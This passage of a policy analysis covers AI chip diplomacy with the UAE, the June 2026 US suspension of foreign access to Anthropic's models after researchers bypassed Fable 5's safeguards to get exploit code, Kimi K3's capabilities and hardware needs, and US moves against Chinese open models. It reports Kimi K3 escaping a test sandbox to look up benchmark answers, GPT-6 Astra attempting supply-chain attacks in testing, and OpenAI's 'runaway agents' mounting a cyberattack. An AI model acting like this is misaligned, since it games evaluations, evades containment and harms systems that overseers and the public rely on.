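The UAE's case is harder to generalise because few states want to host millions of chips, and fewer have the capital and energy to do so. The site is also valuable to American companies because the campus would place their cloud services within 3,200 kilometres of nearly half the world's population. Uganda, by contrast, adapted the larger Sunflower model to its languages in 64 chip-hours and had no plans to use a gigawatt of chips that a supplier could threaten to withhold. Control of chips gives the most power over states that want to become computing hubs and much less over those that want a few useful public services.

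Some of what the UAE gave in return for access had no connection to AI. In explaining the July 2026 rule, BIS cited military cooperation, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and help with Operation Epic Fury. Epic Fury was the name for the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

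Critics suspect a less respectable motive for the rule, which provides for favourable treatment of licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule. Whether or not the investment influenced the decision, the United States can exchange access to chips for many things besides safety.

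### Strategic autonomy

The UAE describes its position differently to different audiences. "We are not hedging," Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba said of its commitment to American technology, and in January 2026 the country joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI and chip supply chains. But MBZUAI advertises its models as sovereign. In June 2026 Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners" (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*). The same week, Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive".

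Soon after the US order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Sharaf said it was "too early to tell" what such decisions would mean for the effort to spread American technology abroad. His caution is understandable, since the UAE was still waiting for most of its chips, and it is not evidence that the country was considering a Chinese supplier.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most states can realistically hope to control how they run models and handle data. The UAE has gone further by training its own large models. But American companies will operate the data centres on its flagship campus, so it has less control over running models there than over the weights it produces. If Washington cut off new chips, MBZUAI could keep using K2-Horizon on its existing hardware, but the UAE's plan to become a computing hub would stall. G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to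 become American companies or seek approval again, which gives Washington an early opportunity to renegotiate.

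## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in a single evening. Unlike G42, which knows when its approval to buy American chips expires, foreign users had no warning. The order lasted less than three weeks, but many politicians and analysts took it as proof that depending on an American closed model is risky. If governments act on that belief, Chinese open-weight models become more valuable to them, even for work that the American models do better.

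### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, such as finding weaknesses in software before attackers do.

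On Friday 12 June, at 5.21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

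Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI companies to submit advanced models for voluntary government review before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. Anthropic had given officials an early look at its new model, but this cooperation did not protect the company or its customers from the suspension.

The government acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Tech Policy Press, American officials also suspected that organisations in China could use American models to attack US infrastructure.

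The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the flaws minor and later reported that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit code.

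If Anthropic's tests are right, the order cut foreigners off from help they could still get from a Chinese supplier. But the tests covered only the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so a method that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would have been far more dangerous.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not restore access to Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next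 day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's method. It does so in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also stops harmless programming requests more often, and Anthropic passes these to an older model. The company promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings when safeguards fail, and computing power for government testing.

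The United States therefore obtained safety commitments from an American company by controlling access. But it offered foreign governments no condition they could meet to restore their citizens' access.

### Why treating access as an export was new

The June order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS, the export-control agency, can send one without public consultation, and it takes effect immediately. BIS has used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they usually concern specific customers and often come before a public rule. The June letter, by contrast, covered foreign nationals worldwide.

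The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two legal grounds: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to require licences where an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground hardly explains why Canadians and the French should lose access.

Lawyers also doubted that using a model counts as exporting it. A customer sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, but the weights stay on the servers. Mayer Brown notes that in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

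The Commerce Department could reply that a model's answers transfer some of its technology, because a rival can use them for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States do not cover the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, so it would be strange to treat a model's answers more strictly.

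Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. Anthropic chose to negotiate. A legal victory would have done little to help foreign customers in the short run, because Anthropic had complied with the order within hours and the controls ended a week after Legion sued.

The shutdown also revealed a problem for a club built around closed models. Under Nordhaus's conditions, a successful club must be able to exclude outsiders at low cost to its members. In June the United States could exclude foreigners only by also excluding its own citizens. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect citizenship information. If Anthropic can sort users by nationality next time, a similar order would do less damage in the United States, and the government could keep it in force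 for longer.

### What other countries said

European politicians responded within days. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been testing the model. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order another step towards making such cut-offs normal.

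Few of them proposed turning to China. Fortune (2026) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted Europe to share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Brando Benifei, an Italian member, told Euronews (2026) that the G7 should not lock allies into "competing AI dependencies".

France's most concrete step was to seek continued access to American AI. At the G7 summit in Evian, President Macron urged the United States not to keep its best models to itself and warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access, Newsday reported. He also talked with other leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI about ways to supply advanced models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The UAE's assistant foreign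 minister said only that it was too early to judge the suspension's effect.

The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the American order and promised access without borders. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Rio de Janeiro's city government also published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen that week. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes all three announcements as responses to the order.

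That is plausible for the marketing and perhaps for the timing, but Z.ai and Rio could not have built their models in a day or two. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2 Think as examples of countries building on Qwen, but both models came out in 2025, months before the order.

### What they did

Evidence that governments changed their spending is much weaker. The European Commission proposed a package of measures on chips, cloud services and AI on 3 June, nine days before the order. Canada published its new AI strategy, which also promised more choice of suppliers, shortly before the order. Malaysia had already budgeted for its sovereign cloud, and in November it accepted American help with the project. The shutdown may have made these existing programmes easier to defend.

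Usage data show no clear rush to Chinese models either. Gülen (2026) reported that Chinese models handled 61 per cent of tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace in February, well before the order. In August, Fortune (2026) put their share at more than 60 per cent. The two figures may not cover exactly the same models, but a large shift in June should have produced a clearer increase.

Chinese models' share of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter did reach a record 58 per cent in mid-July, soon after the shutdown. Fear of another cut-off could have contributed, since American customers had also lost Fable 5, but Fortune attributes the trend to price. The price gap was large enough to explain a lot of switching. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, calculated that the six models with most of OpenRouter's traffic in one August week cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, while Fable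 5 cost $20.

Some customers went back to Anthropic. Ramp, an American company that issues business payment cards, estimates the use of AI models from the bills of 70,000 firms. By its figures, Fable 5 earned about three quarters as much in July as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most expensive mainstream model. The programmer and blogger Willison thinks Fable 5's high cost held it back. Ramp's data mostly concern American businesses, so they provide little evidence of whether foreign customers were as willing to return.

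The reaction may have been muted because the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days before the order, and Anthropic's previous models kept working. Few organisations can have come to depend on it in that time. Withdrawing a model that customers had used daily for a year would be a much harder test of how they respond. OpenRouter's figures would also not include a ministry that reacted by copying Chinese weights to its own servers.

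### The comparison with GPS

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a government can prompt others to build their own version of a technology even if it rarely uses its power to deny them access. Their main example is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems (Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou).

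Europe built Galileo, its own alternative to GPS, although it had been allied with the United States for decades. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no promise of continued access is fully believable. They think the problem is worse for AI than for GPS, which the American government owns, because AI models belong to private companies that also have obligations to shareholders and creditors and could stop a service for commercial reasons.

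*Fable of the Mythos Saga: Ad Hoc US AI Model Controls Could Help China*, published in July by the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, makes a related case. In the earlier formula, the fear of a cut-off lowers F, the value of the American models, and so reduces what a club can ask in exchange for them.

The comparison also suggests that a few months is too soon to look for changed behaviour. Galileo did not offer its first services until 2016. A government that decided in June 2026 to reduce its dependence on American AI might still be writing its tender documents.

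An AI fallback should be quicker and cheaper to set up than a satellite system, however, because someone else has already trained the model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for running open or licensed models for government and critical services would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is a small fraction of what a satellite system costs.

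A fallback model would also go out of date faster than a navigation system. A navigation signal that gave an accurate position in 2016 is still useful today, while a language model from even a year ago is far behind the frontier. A state would have to keep replacing its fallback, which it can do only while developers keep publishing open models. Moonshot did so in July with Kimi K3, which is much stronger than any earlier open model.

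Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. They do not recommend giving up American models. They say governments should store the weights themselves, own enough computing power to run them and regularly practise switching over. Such a fallback could sort security alerts, review code and prioritise software repairs, but it would be less useful against attackers who had a frontier model.

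A state that followed this advice could remain a good American customer. But when Washington next asked it to accept a new condition, its officials could refuse with more confidence, because they would have practised doing without the American model and would know which services would suffer and by how much.

### Would agreed criteria solve the problem?

Defenders of American access can reply that the cut-off was too short to justify a government rebuilding its systems. If a cut-off of this length happened every year, customers would be without the newest model about 5 per cent of the time, and they would still have the previous one.

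Customers did not know on 12 June that access would return by July. Governments plan for cut-offs that last, or that come during a war or a cyberattack. Woodward and Rogoyski also doubt that the episode was a one-off, since governments tend to reuse powers that have worked. On 26 June, the day of the exemption for trusted partners, OpenAI released its new models first to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request.

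A better reply is that the trouble came from how the government acted. It had published no criteria for withdrawing a model and had no milder remedy ready. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for a standard way to assess security risks and for proportionate responses. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards in law. Woodward and Rogoyski would add advance consultation, exceptions for allies, and compensation or other remedies.

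Anthropic has begun drafting criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal scores a method of bypassing safeguards on four points:

- how much ability it gives an attacker beyond what existing tools provide
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily others could find or learn it

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on the first point because weaker models could do the same things, and low on the second because it was narrow. A regulator using this scale would probably have asked for a fix and left the model running. But Anthropic proposed the scale after losing three weeks of business, and officials who thought the same evidence showed a cyber weapon might have scored the method differently.

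Published criteria would make arbitrary shutdowns less likely, but foreign governments would still need to trust that they would last. The Diffusion Framework's detailed rules lasted only four months before a new administration announced their end. A statute or treaty would be harder to abandon than an agency's rule.

A scale for judging safeguards also does not reward a state for its own conduct. In June, countries that regulated AI carefully lost access at the same time as those that did not. A safety club would need to guarantee access to members who followed its rules, perhaps with an exception for emergency suspensions, which would expire after a few days unless the supplier's government justified them to the other members. This guarantee would limit Washington's freedom to act quickly, but it would make membership more valuable. The club could then ask for stricter safety conditions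 before a Chinese open-weight model became the better choice.

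## Kimi K3: what a leading free model can do and what it takes to run

A government that keeps an open-weight model in reserve, as Woodward and Rogoyski advise, has to choose one and find machines that can run it. The strongest candidate in the summer of 2026 was Kimi K3. Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July, about two weeks after Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5, and published the weights on 27 July under its own licence.

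K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, most of these parameters belong to 896 groups called experts. The model uses 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. It accepts text and images and can take in about a million tokens at once.

### General ability

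Moonshot AI conceded in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The scores below come from the model card. GLM-5.2 is the open model that Z.ai released in June.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| Research-level physics (CritPt) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |
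| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
| Very long programming jobs (SWE-Marathon) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Finding information online (BrowseComp) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | – |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | – |

Moonshot ran some of these tests itself and took other scores from public leaderboards. K3 leads on long programming jobs partly because Fable 5's safeguards sent requests to an older Claude model on 35 per cent of the SWE-Marathon tasks.

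On GDPval-AA, a comparison of professional work that uses the Elo rating system from chess, K3 scores 1,686 and Fable 5 scores 1,747. On the usual Elo scale, a 61-point gap means K3's work would beat Fable 5's in about 41 per cent of direct comparisons. An office switching from Fable 5 to K3 would notice lower quality but could carry on with most of its work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) similarly judges K3 and Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks for which customers pay Anthropic. It contrasts them with DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025, which it says nobody used for valuable work.

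Moonshot AI had a successor to K3, called Kimi K3.1 Pro, ready by 23 October. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which developers teach a trained model to carry out tasks. It scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, compared with 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its general index, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

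### The British and American cyber tests

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model's hacking ability. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published it four days before the release of K3's weights.

They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into a working attack. TechInformed explains that a model gets credit for partial progress through 16 measurable capabilities. These range from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

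The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and works without help, using up to 100 million tokens.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to full code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
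| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 |

The 76 per cent figure is from The Decoder, and the others are from the assessment. K3 scored 32 per cent by getting part of the way through many of the tasks, but it finished none of them.

K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the average step reached is a steadier measure. The network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had a route deliberately built into it and no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

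The testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which customers normally cannot do. The table therefore compares the models' capabilities. The gap is smaller for an ordinary customer, because a closed model would often refuse their requests. But the table is a fair guide for a government that hopes to receive a less restricted version for defensive work, as Anthropic's trusted partners did with Mythos 5.

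Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3 before releasing the weights, the agencies ran only a selection of their tests. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The security company Irregular later ran its own copy of the model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found it strong on bounded technical tasks, and particularly good at extending partial access to a system into a complete attack. K3's weaker results on ExploitBench may therefore understate how useful it would be to someone who already had partial access to a system.

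### How far the closed models had moved by December

By December, the closed models of July were out of date. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, the test on which K3 scored 32 per cent. ExploitBench can therefore no longer measure progress at the frontier.

AISI had meanwhile built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately built-in route through it. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's record at 12 successes out of 12. AISI also tested these models with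 their cyber safeguards off. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

AISI did not include K3 in that test. Moonshot itself ranks K3 below GPT-5.6 Sol overall, so K3 would probably have failed as well.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the same jump between two generations of OpenAI models. The success rate on multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. On the easiest group of challenges to find unknown flaws in real products, it rose from 14 to 63 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

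Open models also improved quickly. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3 per cent of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent. Moonshot gave DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash a higher score, 85.7 per cent. These figures are not comparable with ExploitBench scores, and Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models. But the improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro took only three months and needed no new base model, so the July assessment is a poor guide to what open models could do by the end of the year.

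### How many months behind

Researchers often express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time since a closed model first performed as well as today's best open model.

| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | Best open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, Epoch AI | By October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | Several | 4.4 months |
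| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short, specific tasks, but on simulated networks it matched one from nearly seven months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A later estimate by the research group Epoch AI, described in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is near the top of AISI's newer range. Epoch had published it by 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), before the release of K3.1 Pro's weights.

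For general ability the lag is shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites an Epoch estimate of about four months on a broader index. The most recent figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index designed to compare models over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. By 3 December the best closed model scored 368, and the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, so a state that avoided Chinese weights would have been about three months further behind.

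A ministry's lag will usually be longer than these figures, because it grows daily until the next open release, and the ministry then needs time to test and install the new model. Raschka notes that laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, though a foreign government could not have used those.

How far open models trail in ability also depends on how fast closed models improve. Closed models improved quickly at hacking in 2026, so a six-month lag meant a bigger difference in ability than it had a year before. GPT-6 Astra was available by October 2026, so if the lag is four to seven months, an open model of similar ability would appear in the first half of 2027. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jumps that closed models had made in April.

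Low prices may partly make up for the lag, because a user can afford more attempts. AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt on The Last Ones at about $85 with the Claude models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude, although DeepSeek's model made less progress on average.

### The memory K3 needs

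A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses fewer than 4 per cent of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, but all of them must be in memory because the next token may need any of the experts.

Moonshot released K3 in a format called MXFP4, which stores each weight in four bits, or half a byte. That gives

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

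Many data-centre chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, have 80 gigabytes of memory. Dividing 1,400 by 80 gives 17.5, so the weights alone need at least 18 such chips. The same sum for some smaller models shows how unusual this is:

| Model | Parameters | Weights at half a byte each | Minimum hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 7 billion | 3.5 gigabytes | A laptop |
| Uganda's larger Sunflower model | 32 billion | 16 gigabytes | One chip |
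| The UAE's largest K2-Horizon model | 375 billion | 188 gigabytes | 3 chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | 1,400 gigabytes | 18 chips |

The true minimum for K3 is slightly higher because every block of 32 weights in MXFP4 shares an eight-bit scaling factor, which adds a sixteenth to the weights' size. If Moonshot stored all the weights this way, they take up about 1.49 terabytes and need 19 chips. It would be hard to save much by compressing them further, because K3 already has the compression that users often apply to other models. Moonshot trained it to work at four bits from the fine-tuning stage onwards.

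Besides the memory needed for the model itself, running it takes memory for each conversation, so the total grows with the number of users and the length of their conversations. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips with very fast connections between them. Newer chips have more memory, and the model card on Hugging Face's pages for Dell customers lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible. Eight of these chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, so a single server could hold the model, but it would support fewer users than the installation Moonshot recommends.

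At the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, renting 19 chips costs about $670,000 a year and renting 64 costs $2.2 million, before salaries. Either figure is small for a national government. Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a domestic fallback is much higher, starting in the tens of millions of dollars, because it includes infrastructure for the whole of government and for critical services.

For light use, buying from Moonshot is cheaper. K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million output tokens, so $2.2 million would buy about 220 billion, not counting the charge for input. A ministry that needs only a few billion would save a lot by using Moonshot's servers, but Moonshot could then cut off its access. Running the open weights independently avoids that risk, but the cost per token is low only for a user with enough work to keep dozens of chips busy.

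### What safety conditions lose when K3 circulates

K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the simulated network when UK AISI and CAISI told it to. Stronger safeguards might not have lasted, since people who have a model's published weights can remove them. The two agencies published their finding about K3's safeguards before the weights came out, but neither government could make a Chinese company delay the release. American officials and legislators have since proposed restrictions on Chinese open models.

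AISI points out that a developer that publishes weights also permanently gives up the ability to monitor and ban individual users. OpenAI, which keeps the weights of its Astra models private, can apply stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

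Safeguards on closed models fail too, but Anthropic could fix Fable 5's for every customer at once. If a researcher found a similar weakness in K3, Moonshot could fix only its own service and its next release.

A safety club therefore loses bargaining power and also protects its members less. Suppose a state accepts the conditions, tests its models and monitors its data centres. A criminal group elsewhere can still run K3 without supervision and use it to attack that state's hospitals. The state has met all the conditions but gets only part of the protection it was supposed to receive in return. Officials who see this will be less willing to accept the same conditions, even if the closed models on offer are as good as before.

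The harm from K3 itself was probably modest. It completed none of the 41 browser attacks, so it is a danger mainly to small networks with poor security, and closed models could already do more. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before similar ability becomes freely available, but K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's exploit test suggests they have little time.

Moonshot published little about K3's safety. Neither its launch post nor its model card has a section on dangerous abilities or on how well the safeguards work. The model card reports how many tasks Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 refused or passed to another model on Moonshot's internal coding test, which includes some cybersecurity work. It gives no such count for K3.

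The launch post warns that K3 can be too proactive and make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. Moonshot advises developers to state explicit limits in their instructions. The warning was apt, since in August K3 escaped from a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin recounts. A ministry that wanted K3 to work unattended on its network would have to build its own restrictions.

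With K3.1 Pro, Moonshot went further and removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. A version trained without these cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks on its exploit test, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The cuts therefore lowered the score by 9.5 points, far less than the rest of the additional training had raised it. Removing obvious hacking material evidently does little when a model is also learning to be an excellent programmer, since the two skills overlap. Still, Moonshot measured and disclosed the effect, which gives other governments a standard to hold the next developer to.

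### Which states can replace a closed model with K3

K3 is a good substitute for American models if a state has a modern data centre, engineers to run it and a lot of programming, research or office work. The UAE could run it on 64 chips, fewer than one in 500 of those that Washington licensed G42 to buy. YTL in Malaysia also has ample hardware. Even Russia could run one or two installations. The 800 A100 chips that Yandex used to train its 2022 model would be enough for a dozen installations of the recommended size, although these older chips do not support K3's number formats directly and would run it slowly. For this kind of work, losing American models would set these states back by roughly three or four months of progress, or somewhat more if they were slow to install new releases, and they would worry more about the supply of further chips.

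Uganda is in a different position, because the eight H200 chips on which Sunbird AI trained its larger model have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, too little to load K3. The government could rent enough chips abroad or buy access from a company that hosts the model, but its service would then depend on a foreign supplier again. It could still change supplier without changing model, since several companies can host the same open weights. K3 also may not be what Uganda most needs. Moonshot's table of results includes no test of Luganda or any other African language, and a small model that translates well and runs on a district office's computer is more useful there than one that designs software.

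K3 cannot replace the best closed models for any state's cyber defence. A government that wants to find the flaws in its power grid before an attacker does needs a model at least as good as the attacker's, and in December that meant one in the class of GPT-6.2 Astra. Providers of such models could still attach strict conditions, because K3, the free alternative, is much weaker at this work.

The spread of open models may even strengthen the supplier's position here. Once criminals can download K3 or its successors, every government with poorly defended networks more urgently needs help securing them. In the earlier formula, a better free model raises O, the value of doing without the club, but it can also raise F, the value of the club's models, when a state needs them for defense. States with no interest in a better chatbot might accept the club's conditions in return for early access to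 defensive models and engineers to help use them.

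## American proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models

The US government can try to stop Americans from using models like Kimi K3, though it cannot stop Moonshot from publishing them. Officials had considered this before K3 came out, and its release revived the idea in July 2026. By December the government had limited which models its own agencies could use but left private companies free to build on Chinese weights. Many American companies do, so a club that wanted its members to give up Chinese models would first have to persuade the United States, its leading member.

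### What officials considered and what they adopted

In 2025 the Trump administration considered four ways of discouraging Americans from using Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials who thought regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, when the debate resumed.

| Proposal | What happened to it |
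|---|---|
| Put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them | Officials held back in 2025 and threatened it again in July 2026 |
| Let US firms host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | Officials dropped it in 2025 and reconsidered it in 2026 |
| Use powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models | The Commerce Department circulated draft rules in 2025 but never issued them |
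| Publish a security advisory | Officials dropped it in 2025; three agencies issued a joint advisory in September 2026 |
| Impose sanctions for covert distillation | The Treasury Secretary threatened it in July 2026 |
| Stop government bodies from using Chinese AI | Adopted for DeepSeek at the Pentagon, then more widely for civilian agencies |

Of the proposed restrictions, the Entity List came closest to being used. A government committee approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the administration did not publish the listings because it feared friction with Beijing (The Next Web, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and listings for companies that covertly distilled American models on an industrial scale (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).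 No listing had followed by 15 October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

A listing might achieve less than either side expects, because it restricts what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads published weights sends it nothing. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, is already on the list and Americans still use its models, although Axios describes a listing as a way to cut off American access. In July, Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse and contain a cyberattack by OpenAI's runaway agents, KrASIA reported.

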